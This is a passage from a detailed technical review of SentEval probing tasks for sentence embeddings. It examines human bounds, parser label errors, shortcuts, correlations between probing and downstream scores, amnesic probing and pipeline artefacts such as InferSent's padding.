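| TopConst | 20 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 2 | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| SubjNum | 2 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 82.1 | 88.0 |
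| ObjNum | 2 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| SOMO | 2 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 54.2 | 81.2 |
| CoordInv | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 85.0 |

The last column combines three kinds of estimate. For the surface tasks, Conneau and colleagues set the bound at 100% without running an experiment, because a patient person could always find the answer.

For the five tasks with parser labels, the figure is the parser's accuracy. One author with linguistic training checked 200 random test sentences per task and counted how many the automatic procedure had annotated correctly. The bound of 85.0% for Tense therefore means that 170 of 200 sentences were right. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 90%. It is also unclear whether the author counted a sentence as an error when the parser had chosen the wrong verb but the right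 tense. If so, more than 85% of the labels are correct.

Only BShift, SOMO and CoordInv have bounds based on ordinary readers. Conneau and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to recruit people in English-speaking countries to judge 1,000 test sentences per task. To filter out careless workers, two of the authors independently labelled 200 sentences from each task, and the sentences they agreed on became a control set. The team kept a worker's judgements only if the worker had rated at least ten control sentences and got at least 90% of them right. The majority opinion on each sentence counted as the human answer.

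Every sentence started with at least ten judgements, but after filtering, SOMO had an average of 2.5 per sentence and CoordInv 2.9, compared with 12 for BShift. A majority among two or three people is not much more reliable than one person's opinion. The filter also kept only workers who did well on sentences that two experts had found clear enough to agree on, so the bounds describe careful readers more than typical ones.

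Readers made many of their errors on SOMO because a random replacement sometimes produces a good sentence. For example, "He pulled out the large round onion" was originally about a cork. The readers judged 62% of the SOMO sentences to be intact, but only 48% were. Given their accuracy of 81.2%, they must have overlooked the replacement in about a third of the altered sentences and wrongly rejected only about 5% of the intact ones. A probe that scored well above 81% would be detecting changes that careful readers do not notice.

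### Redundancy in natural sentences

In their slides, Conneau and colleagues call the tasks "horse-free", apparently an allusion to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. As an example of the care they took, they mention removing words that strongly predict a class. Readers can use the baselines to check how well this worked.

The control for length works well on TreeDepth, where the length baseline is only 0.2 points better than the majority vote. It works less well on Tense, where the length baseline reaches 56.5%, and on TopConst, where it scores 9.3% against 5.0% for the majority vote. Conneau and colleagues had questioned whether Shi and colleagues controlled for length in their versions of these two tasks.

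Words are a stronger cue. Naive Bayes reaches 77.7% on Tense, although the main verbs in the test set never served as main verbs in the training set, because most sentences have other verbs, usually in the same tense. The words it associated most strongly with the past included "sensed", "lied" and "announced", and those for the present included "uses", "chuckles" and "frowns". These words can appear in a test sentence without being its main verb.

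Averaged word vectors make better use of this redundancy. The vectors of different past-tense verbs have something in common, so a probe can recognise a past-tense verb that was absent from its training data. The average contains no information about which verb belongs to the main clause, but that rarely matters. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of the test sentences for Tense, 75.9% for SubjNum and 78.7% for ObjNum, the target's tense or number was also the most common one in the sentence.

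A program that counted the verbs in each tense and chose the more common one would thus score about 95% on Tense, more than any encoder in the study. It would fail only on sentences such as "He thinks that she lied and stole", where the main verb is in the present and the other two are in the past. About 480 of the 10,000 test sentences are like this. A probe could get all of them wrong and still beat the published scores, so a high score on Tense is no evidence that an embedding distinguishes the main verb from the others. Accuracy on these sentences alone would have been a much more demanding test, but Conneau and colleagues do not report it.

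The two number tasks are better in this respect. In SubjNum, about 2,400 test sentences have a subject whose number differs from the majority. To reach 90% accuracy, a probe that got every other sentence right would need to get almost 60% of these right. The averages still do better than counting alone would allow (82.1% against 75.9%), so they must contain other clues. For subjects, verb forms such as "was" and "were" are likely clues. For objects, Mohebbi and colleagues found that the articles "a" and "an" were among the tokens that contributed most to the probe's answers.

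Conneau and colleagues report a "healthy gap" between the best baseline and the human bound on every task except the two surface tasks. This is not true of Tense in the table, where the averages score 89.1%, above the bound of 85.0%. The gaps on SubjNum and ObjNum are only about six and seven points, close to the uncertainty of a bound based on 200 sentences.

TopConst is vulnerable to a related shortcut. Averaged word vectors reach 68.1% on this task, far above the 41.9% for word counts. Conneau and colleagues suspect that word vectors indicate parts of speech, which in turn suggest the sentence's structure. A question such as "How long before you leave us again?" has to contain a question word and often has an auxiliary verb, so a probe can recognise its class without information about how the words are grouped.

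The averages score 54.2% on SOMO and 54.8% on CoordInv, which is slightly better than chance, although Conneau and colleagues describe the performance as random. With 10,000 test sentences, chance results should nearly always fall between 49% and 51%. The CoordInv result is particularly surprising because changing the order of two clauses should not change the average of their word vectors. Capitalisation may explain it. In the example above, "They" becomes "they" when its clause moves to the end, and fastText can have different vectors for the two. If it does, a classifier could use the average to tell which word came first.

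### Errors in the parser's labels

A label from a parser can be wrong, and an encoder can learn to make the same mistakes. Conneau and colleagues trained one encoder, Seq2Tree, to turn sentences into the trees that the Stanford Parser produces for them. Its training sentences came from the European Parliament, not from novels, but the parser was the same one that had supplied the labels for the probing tasks. With max pooling, the encoder scored above the human bound on four of the five tasks with parser labels:

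| Task | Seq2Tree | Human bound |
|---|---|---|
| TreeDepth | 63.8 | 84.0 |
| TopConst | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| SubjNum | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| ObjNum | 95.1 | 86.5 |

Conneau and colleagues conclude that Seq2Tree had learned to imitate the parser's errors, and that its high scores on these tasks are probably an artefact. If 88% of the SubjNum labels are correct and the probe matched all of them, the other 7.1 points of its score must come from sentences with wrong labels, which is more than half of the 12% that the parser got wrong. The bound is uncertain, so the true share could be smaller, but this uncertainty is unlikely to explain the whole difference on either number task.

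The "human bound" on these tasks is therefore roughly the score that a perfect linguist would get, and a perfect copy of the parser could exceed it by scoring 100%. Seq2Tree's advantage over encoders trained on translation disappears on SOMO and CoordInv, whose labels depend on the parser only indirectly. On BShift, however, Seq2Tree scores 82.1%, against about 73% for the translation encoders. BShift's labels record which sentences a program altered and do not depend on the parser, so at least part of what Seq2Tree learned about syntax is real.

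Mohebbi and colleagues excluded SubjNum because they had found "significant labeling issues", which they suggested could explain the low human performance on it. However, SubjNum's published human bound of 88.0% is the highest of the five tasks with parser labels, and Mohebbi and colleagues kept Tense and ObjNum, which have lower bounds.

### Class balance

According to Conneau and colleagues, all ten datasets are balanced, with the same number of sentences in each class. TreeDepth has eight classes, so if it were balanced, always guessing the most common class would be right 12.5% of the time. The published figure is 17.9%. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) lists the ratio of the largest class to the smallest for six of the ten tasks. The ratio is 2.2:1 for TreeDepth and 1:1 for the other five.

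The number of depths is also uncertain, since Conneau and colleagues describe eight but Hugging Face's program lists only seven labels, from 5 to 11. Even with seven equal classes, the majority vote would score only 14.3%, so a missing class cannot explain the discrepancy. The imbalance probably comes from sampling sentences so that depth doesn't correlate with length, because short sentences with very deep trees and long ones with very shallow trees are both rare.

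Two other majority figures also look wrong, probably for a different reason. Eger and colleagues found both datasets balanced, so the figure would be 16.7% for the six classes of SentLen, not the published 20.0%, and 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of WC, not 0.5%. The published WC figure would be correct for 200 classes, and a comment in SentEval's code describes the task as having "200 target words". The comment and the figure may both be left over from an earlier version of the task. The 20.0% for SentLen would fit an earlier version with five ranges, but the code contains no similar trace of one.

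Readers should therefore compare a TreeDepth score with 17.9%, not 12.5%. A larger class imbalance could do more harm. Eger and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on versions of four two-way tasks in which one class was five or ten times as large as the other, and checked whether seven encoders scored similarly relative to one another as they did on balanced data. The correlation with the balanced results was typically between 0.6 and 0.8 on BShift and a subject-verb agreement task, but typically zero on SubjNum and a task about active and passive sentences. They did not test a ratio as mild as TreeDepth's.

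### Why word counts score below chance on SOMO

Naive Bayes classifies 38.0% of the SOMO test sentences correctly, or 39.9% if it also counts word pairs. A classifier with no useful clue would score about 50%, so the 38.0% score means that Naive Bayes learned a pattern in the training data that is reversed in the test data. Reversing its predictions would give 62% accuracy. Conneau and colleagues nevertheless take the 39.9% score as confirmation that superficial clues from word pairs do not give the replacement away.

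Conneau and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One plausible cause is their rule that no word may be a replacement in more than one of the three sets. Suppose the program inserted "spoonful" into 40 training sentences, and the word also occurs naturally in ten intact sentences and eight altered ones. It is slightly rarer in the altered ones because each has lost one of its original nouns or verbs. "Spoonful" then appears in 48 altered sentences and ten intact ones, so Naive Bayes treats it as strong evidence of alteration. In the test set, the rule prevents "spoonful" from being a replacement, so every occurrence is natural and the evidence is misleading.

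The opposite happens with words that the program inserted into test sentences. If "onion" is one of them, it cannot have been a replacement in the training set. It occurred there only naturally, say in ten intact sentences and eight altered ones, so Naive Bayes treats it as a weak sign that a sentence is intact. When "onion" is inserted into a test sentence, it counts as evidence for the wrong answer. Intact test sentences tend to contain more words like "spoonful", and altered ones always contain a word like "onion", so both errors push accuracy below 50%.

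This explanation is an inference from how the dataset was built, and it depends on what the rule counts as a repeated replacement. If the rule forbids only repeating the same pair of words, such as "spoonful" for "ploy", then "spoonful" could still replace another word in the test set, and the effect would be weaker. Dividing the sentences at random and running Naive Bayes again would test this. If the rule is responsible, accuracy should rise above 50%.

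If the inference is correct, the control not only removes a shortcut but also penalises any probe that memorises which words served as replacements. Such memorising is clearly easier when the embedding preserves individual words. However, the validation set follows the same rule, so choosing the penalty and the stopping point by validation accuracy should favour probes that have memorised less.

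## What did the tasks show about encoders, and do the scores predict usefulness?

Conneau and colleagues ran the ten probing tasks on encoders that differed in architecture and training. Transformers have since replaced all of these encoders in practice, but the comparison is still instructive because it varies architecture and training separately.

### The encoders of 2018

The three architectures were a BiLSTM with last-state pooling, a BiLSTM with max pooling, and a gated convolutional network. The convolutional network computes each word's vector from a small window of neighbouring words, and covers a wider stretch of the sentence with each of its eight layers. All three received the same fastText word vectors, which stayed fixed during training.

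Each architecture was paired with seven training objectives:

- translating English into French, German or Finnish (three objectives), with about two million sentences each from the European Parliament
- reproducing the input sentence (AutoEncoder)
- producing the Stanford Parser's tree for the sentence (Seq2Tree)
- predicting the next sentence in a novel (SkipThought)
- natural language inference (NLI), with about a million sentence pairs

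An untrained version of each architecture brings the total to 24 encoders.

The three architectures did about equally well in training. On translation into French, their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, ranged from 25.9 to 27.3. But their embeddings gave different results on probing tasks such as SOMO, which tests whether a noun or verb has been replaced. There, the French-trained encoders reached 52.0% with last-state pooling, 66.1% with convolutions and 73.2% with max pooling. An encoder's performance on its training task is therefore a poor guide to what information a probe can extract from its embeddings.

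The next table compares three versions of the max-pooling BiLSTM against averaged fastText vectors. The figures are percentage accuracies from MLP probes, except for WC, which uses logistic regression.

| Task | Averaged vectors | Untrained | English–French | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 71.7 |
| WC | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 87.3 |
| TreeDepth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 41.6 |
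| TopConst | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 70.5 |
| BShift | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 65.1 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| SubjNum | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 80.7 |
| ObjNum | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 80.3 |
| SOMO | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| CoordInv | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 66.8 |

Translation training gives higher scores than inference training on every task except WC, where it scores 29 points lower. The differences are much the same with logistic regression probes. Conneau and colleagues suggest that an encoder learns richer linguistic features from translation. This is plausible for SubjNum, since a French verb has to agree with its subject.

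On the downstream tasks, by contrast, the inference-trained encoder does better on eight of the 11 that Conneau and colleagues report, including product reviews (86.7% against 81.1% on CR) and film reviews (83.5% against 77.7% on SST-2). The translation-trained encoder does better on SUBJ, MRPC and TREC. Part of the inference encoder's advantage arises because SICK-E is itself an inference task and SICK-R uses the same sentences, but this can't explain its higher scores on the reviews.

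The mismatch is even clearer with the untrained encoder, which had higher probing scores than the encoder trained on natural language inference but was less useful on downstream tasks. Inference training lowered the score on all ten probing tasks, by between 1.3 points (TopConst) and 11.2 points (SOMO). It raised the score on ten of the 11 downstream tasks and left SUBJ unchanged at 90.0%.

A low probing score may not mean that the information is absent. The auto-encoder with max pooling was trained to reproduce a sentence's words from its embedding, yet it scores only 17.5% on WC, compared with 99.1% on SentLen. Conneau and colleagues suspect that it stores the words in a complex form that their probe cannot easily read. However, their table of training results omits the auto-encoder, so it is unclear how well it reproduced sentences, and some of the words may be missing from the embedding.

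### What training changed

On SOMO, most training objectives made almost no difference to the max-pooling BiLSTM's score. Random weights gave 73.3%, six of the seven objectives gave between 73.2% and 73.6%, and inference training lowered the score. No BiLSTM with last-state pooling scored above 55.6%.

Conneau and colleagues could not fully explain why an untrained network does so well. Random recurrent weights preserve some information about each word's position, but position alone should not help, because the replaced word can be almost anywhere in the sentence. The researchers also compared the probe's answers with the human judgements. The probe labelled 83% of the sentences as altered, although only 52% were. It must therefore have mislabelled at least 31 of every 48 intact sentences, so its accuracy on this sample was at most 69%, lower than its 73.3% on the full test set. Conneau and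 colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy.

They saw no clear reason for its mistakes. The probe may have relied on a pattern in how the program chose replacement words. If so, the score has little to do with whether a word makes sense in its sentence. Without the untrained encoder for comparison, a reader would probably have attributed the 73.2% to translation training.

The team also repeated the probing tasks after each epoch of training. For the translation encoders, most scores levelled off early while translation quality kept improving. SOMO stayed flat, SentLen fell and WC kept rising, but WC for French still ended at 58.3%, far below the untrained encoder's 88.8%. The first epoch must therefore have left the probe unable to recover many words, and later epochs reversed only part of the loss.

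Conneau and colleagues interpret the fall in SentLen scores as a sign that an encoder forgets superficial features as it captures deeper ones. Their curves only partly support this, because scores on most of the deeper tasks had stopped rising. The probing tasks mostly did not measure what the encoders were still learning about translation.

### Do probing scores go together with downstream scores?

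A pattern found in two encoders may not hold for others, so Conneau and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between probing and downstream scores across more than 40 encoders. WC correlated positively with every downstream task, and SentLen correlated negatively with most of them. SOMO and CoordInv had the most positive correlations after WC. TopConst and the two number tasks correlated negatively with several sentiment and similarity tasks.

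They concluded that the downstream tasks require little abstract knowledge, since an encoder can score well by preserving the words in a sentence. They also offered a reason for some of the negative correlations. SICK-R includes, by design, pairs of active and passive sentences with the same meaning but different structures, so an embedding that records structure in detail may make them look too dissimilar.

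Other encoders gave a different picture. In the same year, Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, ran SentEval on 11 encoders that had much less in common:

- averages of word2vec, GloVe and fastText vectors
- p-mean, which joins several kinds of average over several sets of word vectors
- three versions of ELMo, a BiLSTM language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence, averaged over the words
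- two versions of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, one a transformer and the other a network that starts from averaged word vectors
- InferSent and SkipThought

The embeddings had between 300 and 4,800 dimensions. Perone and colleagues used an MLP with 50 hidden units for both kinds of task, except for WC, where they used logistic regression. ELMo was best on five of the nine downstream classification tasks, but no encoder was best on every task.

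Two results departed from the earlier correlations. ELMo had the highest SentLen score (89.3%) and was among the best on downstream tasks. The p-mean embeddings had the highest WC score (98.9%) but did not beat ELMo, InferSent or the transformer version of the Universal Sentence Encoder overall.

The last of these has the lowest WC score of the 11 encoders (54.2%), and SkipThought beats it on nine of the ten probing tasks. But it beats SkipThought on six of nine downstream classification tasks. Its correlations with human ratings on the STS tasks from 2012 to 2016 are also higher, between 0.61 and 0.74, compared with 0.29 to 0.52 for SkipThought.

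Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, used these scores to calculate how strongly each of the ten probing tasks correlated with the downstream tasks. SentLen had the highest average correlation (0.83) and WC the lowest (0.04), with an average of 0.64 across all the probing tasks. They wrote that the SentLen result, taken at face value, may mean that downstream tasks reward superficial features. Conneau and colleagues had earlier drawn nearly the same conclusion from the opposite result.

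### Why the choice of encoders can reverse a correlation

A correlation across encoders depends on how the encoders differ. The table below shows this for one downstream task, the SST-2 film reviews. Its Spearman correlations are calculated from the two teams' published scores.

| Encoders | SentLen and SST-2 | WC and SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues: eight max-pooling BiLSTMs | −0.93 | 0.61 |
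| The same without AutoEncoder and Seq2Tree | −0.89 | 0.06 |
| Perone and colleagues: all 11 encoders | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| The same without the transformer version of the Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The eight BiLSTMs share an architecture and word vectors, so they differ only in training. From the embeddings of the two trained with the AutoEncoder and Seq2Tree objectives, a probe can recover sentence length (SentLen) almost perfectly but hardly any of the words (WC). These two encoders also score lowest on film reviews (SST-2). Without them, the positive correlation between WC and SST-2 nearly disappears, but the negative correlation between SentLen and SST-2 remains.

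The 11 encoders tested by Perone and colleagues differ mainly in design and size. The four with the lowest SentLen scores are the averages of word2vec, fastText and GloVe vectors and the averaging version of the Universal Sentence Encoder. Their embeddings have only 300 or 512 dimensions, and all four are among the five worst encoders on SST-2. Larger and more elaborate encoders do better on both tasks, which is enough to produce a strong positive correlation between the two scores even if sentence length is useless for judging a review.

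WC also separates these encoders poorly. Seven of the 11 score between 88.7% and 98.9%, so their order depends on differences that may not matter to any application. With only 11 encoders, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the three versions of ELMo are not independent observations.

Eger and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how far downstream tasks benefit from the properties that the probing tasks test. To show that encoding words helps with sentiment, a researcher would have to change only how well one encoder preserves words. Neither set of encoders comes close to isolating that property.

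More recent attempts to predict the usefulness of embeddings don't rely on linguistic properties. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) studied 25 embedding models on five tasks from MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings. For paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation, they measured how far the two sides have the same nearest neighbours. Correlations between their measures and task performance reached 0.97. This is partly to be expected, because placing matching texts in matching neighbourhoods is already a large part of finding the match.

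*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) reports a more modest but broader result. Across 25 embedding models and 30 tasks, a score calculated without labels from the representations in a model's layers had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 with MTEB scores. The correlation was significant on 28 of the tasks.

### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

Sentiment tasks may be the wrong test for a syntax probe. A fairer test would compare a model's probing scores with how well it handles grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 32 language models with up to eight billion parameters.

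Three kinds of probe were trained to recover the grammatical links between the words of a sentence from the models' hidden states. One of them, the structural probe, maps the word vectors into a smaller space where the distance between two words should match the number of links between them. It is scored by the share of links it gets right. These probes work on word vectors, whereas SentEval's work on sentence embeddings, but both raise the question of whether probe scores predict usefulness.

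The measure of behaviour was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that cover 13 grammatical phenomena. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

Across the 32 models, no probe's score significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. The structural probe had a slope of 0.133, meaning that a probing score ten points higher went with a BLiMP score about 1.3 points higher. This relationship could easily be due to chance (p = 0.117), and the probe's score explained only about 5% of the variation between models. On subject–verb agreement, where a link between subject and verb should matter most, the slope was slightly negative.

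Of the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement, as in "herself" after a female subject, gave a significant result. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because of a control probe they trained to predict the distances between the GloVe vectors of words with the same part of speech. The control task involves no syntax, but its scores also correlated strongly with one of BLiMP's tests of word forms.

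They also checked, sentence by sentence, whether the probe had found the link that determines the right answer in difficult pairs, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases, about what would be expected by chance.

With thirty-two models, the study could detect a strong correlation but might miss a weak one, and a regression has little variation to explain when the models' BLiMP scores are close together. The results still rule out using a syntax probe as a substitute for a grammar test, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour directly.

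### Encoding a property without needing it

Even a strong correlation also does not show whether a model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with three of SentEval's tasks (Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum). They trained encoders on an inference dataset with all variation in the property removed.

For tense, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past, which left about 70,000 of 393,000 training pairs. If every sentence is in the past, tense cannot help decide whether one sentence entails another. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects. For comparison, they trained a second set of encoders on random samples of the full dataset, equal in size to the restricted sets. They then probed both sets of encoders with an MLP of 200 hidden units.

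These are the probing accuracies for the BiLSTM with max pooling, in per cent:

| Property | Random sample | Property held constant | Random sample, no pretrained word vectors | Held constant, no pretrained word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| SubjNum | 78.6 | 79.5 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| ObjNum | 74.8 | 72.4 | 64.7 | 64.3 |

Holding the property constant during training made little difference to probe accuracy. A probe could still detect tense in an encoder whose training task did not require it. Conneau and colleagues' inference-trained encoders had similar scores on these tasks, so those scores are not evidence that inference requires tense or number.

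Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on Tense fell by about 20 points to 61%, and again it barely mattered whether the property varied in training. That 61% is not impressive, because sentence length alone gives 56.5% on SentEval's Tense data.

The control was not perfect. The rules for selecting sentences agreed with SentEval's own labels in only 88% to 89% of cases, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "past" set. The rules also applied only to the main verb, so other verbs could still vary.

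A synthetic experiment by Ravichander and colleagues avoids these problems. They generated strings of the letters a and b and trained a BiLSTM to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. They then inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the embedding with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell as the embeddings shrank from 600 numbers to 10, while performance on the main task hardly suffered. Larger embeddings apparently have more room for information the task doesn't require.

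These results count against using a probe to find out how the original model does its job. They matter less to someone who wants to pass frozen embeddings to a new classifier, because the classifier can use any information in the embeddings, regardless of why it is there. Ravichander and colleagues accept probing for this second purpose.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

A more direct test is to delete the property from a model's representations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020).

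A linear probe defines a direction w in the space of representations. To erase that direction from a vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

where w has length 1. If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). One deletion is rarely enough. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the reason with a vector that stores the same label twice, (y, y). Erasing the first number defeats the original probe, but a new probe simply reads the second. In his experiments with small sequence models, retrained probes recovered their original accuracy after such a deletion.

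Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe, erased the directions it used from the vectors, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's final layer and measured how often it predicted the right word. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

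The table gives their results in per cent. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation of the word | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
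| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases with over 80% accuracy, but deleting this information from BERT did not harm its performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six data points are very few for a correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them by the last one.

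The starting accuracy was high because BERT could see the word it had to predict in this version of the experiment, so the task was closer to copying than to guessing. With the word hidden, accuracy started at about 57%. Deleting the 12 parts of speech then reduced it to 33%, compared with 55% for random deletion, and deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

The largest effects in the table are the least trustworthy. To erase grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and random deletion did almost as much damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of them.

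They then tried two methods that need only one direction per class. Mean projection erases the difference between the average vector of a class and the average of all the others. LEACE erases everything about the property that a linear probe could use, while changing the vectors as little as possible. When they deleted grammatical relations, BERT still predicted 79.5% of the words with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, compared with 8.7% when they repeated INLP. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94%.

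BERT's final layer therefore uses grammatical relations to predict words, but far less than the original figures suggested. A deletion can remove too little, as in Jiang's experiments, or too much, as with INLP, and either error changes the result. All of these methods also leave information that only a non-linear probe could detect.

### Interventions in later language models

The newest evidence comes closest to a SentEval task when it concerns grammatical number. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "the men in the park". They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a short list of active features drawn from a very large set.

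Some of these features mark a noun as plural. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed them from a plural subject, the model produced a singular verb, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce a plural verb. The features that mark the singular had less influence, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Experiments with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

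These models evidently use the subject's number. But Pythia-70M also marked plural nouns with features that researchers could change without affecting the verb. A SubjNum probe could rely on either kind of feature and get the same score.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of mismatch directly in *Decodability is Not Causality*, though for truth rather than grammar. They ranked the features of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely they align with a probe that separates true from false statements, and again by how strongly they affect the model's choice between answering "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

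Deleting features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Deleting the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and deleting the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

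The gap between what a probe can recover and what affects a model's predictions also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear maps could recover a word's broader category from the hidden states of all four models tested. Changing the states along the same directions substantially affected Llama 3.1 8B's predictions, but often had only a weak effect on Qwen3 14B's.

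## Does a fixed pipeline make scores comparable?

Conneau and Kiela wanted SentEval to make research on sentence embeddings "fairer, less cumbersome and more centralized". On small datasets, which encoder scores higher can depend on a handful of test sentences, so a difference between two groups' scores may come from the set-up rather than the encoders.

The SentEval paper's own results show how the choice of classifier can change a score. TREC has 500 test questions, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points. SkipThought scores 88.4% and InferSent 88.2%, a difference of one question. With the same averaged GloVe vectors, replacing logistic regression with an MLP raises the score from 83.0% to 85.2%, a difference of 11 questions. If one group had used logistic regression and another an MLP, a reader could have mistaken the difference for progress in the embeddings.

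When every group runs the same pipeline, differences between pipelines can't explain a gap in scores. The gap could still be due to chance, because a different set of 500 questions would give a slightly different score. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

A shared pipeline puts every encoder through the same procedure, but that procedure may suit some encoders better than others. A fixed classifier may work better with high-dimensional vectors than with low-dimensional ones, and a fixed similarity measure may work better with vectors centred on zero.

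### How batching favoured InferSent

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, report that a harmless-looking step of SentEval helped some encoders and not others. SentEval sorts sentences by length before batching them. Encoders usually pad the shorter sentences in a batch with zeros so that all have the same length. InferSent's original code included this padding when it took the maximum over the words, so if a feature was negative at every word of a padded sentence, its maximum was zero.

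This visibly changed the embeddings of padded sentences, affecting 23% of the sentences in MR and 59% in CR. Of the affected sentences, 91% in MR and 82% in CR had the same label, though length itself had almost no correlation with the label. A sort that breaks ties by label would produce this pattern. Among sentences of equal length, the positive ones would come last, so they would share a batch with longer sentences and receive padding. The classifier could then use the zeros as a clue to the label.

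Every encoder went through the same sorting, but only those that pooled over padding could benefit from it. When Wieting and Kiela shuffled the sentences before batching, accuracy fell markedly on MR and CR. InferSent's published score on CR is 86.3%, which in Conneau and Kiela's table equals the score of the best system trained directly on that task. Wieting and Kiela retrained InferSent without pooling over the padding and got 83.4%.

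### Embedding size

Logistic regression learns one weight per embedding dimension for each class, plus a bias. On the word-content task (WC), which has 1,000 classes, the number of parameters is

1,000 × (300 + 1) = 301,000 for an embedding with 300 dimensions
1,000 × (4,096 + 1) = 4,097,000 for one with 4,096

Both classifiers are trained on 100,000 sentences, so the one for averaged word vectors has about three parameters per training sentence and the one for InferSent has 41. Wieting and Kiela call the extra parameters an "unfair advantage".

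The size of an embedding also affects which labellings a linear classifier can fit. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points in every possible way if they are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). SentEval trains each final classifier for CR on about 3,420 reviews. With InferSent's 4,096 dimensions, the classifier could fit any labels for these reviews, even random ones, and only the penalty and early stopping prevent this. With 300 dimensions, such a fit is guaranteed only for up to 301 reviews. Fitting the training data does not ensure good test results, so whether larger embeddings score higher has to be tested by experiment.

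Eger and colleagues trained word2vec vectors of increasing size on Wikipedia, averaged them into sentence embeddings, and ran six of SentEval's classification tasks with the default settings. The mean score rose with vector size, but by less with each increase. The other encoders they tested had between 300 and 4,096 dimensions. Two of these, the Universal Sentence Encoder and Sent2Vec (which averages vectors for words and short word sequences), had little or no advantage over plain averages of the same size. A reader who compared either one with 300-dimensional averages would therefore credit the encoder with a gain that larger word vectors could also have provided.

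Wieting and Kiela asked how far size can go without any training. They built three encoders with random weights on top of GloVe vectors:

- BOREP ("bag of random embedding projections") multiplies each word vector by a random matrix with 4,096 rows and pools the results.
- The random LSTM has InferSent's architecture but no training.
- The echo state network is a simpler recurrent network, with random weights scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades.

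The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for STS-B, which is a Pearson correlation times 100. InferSent is the retrained version.

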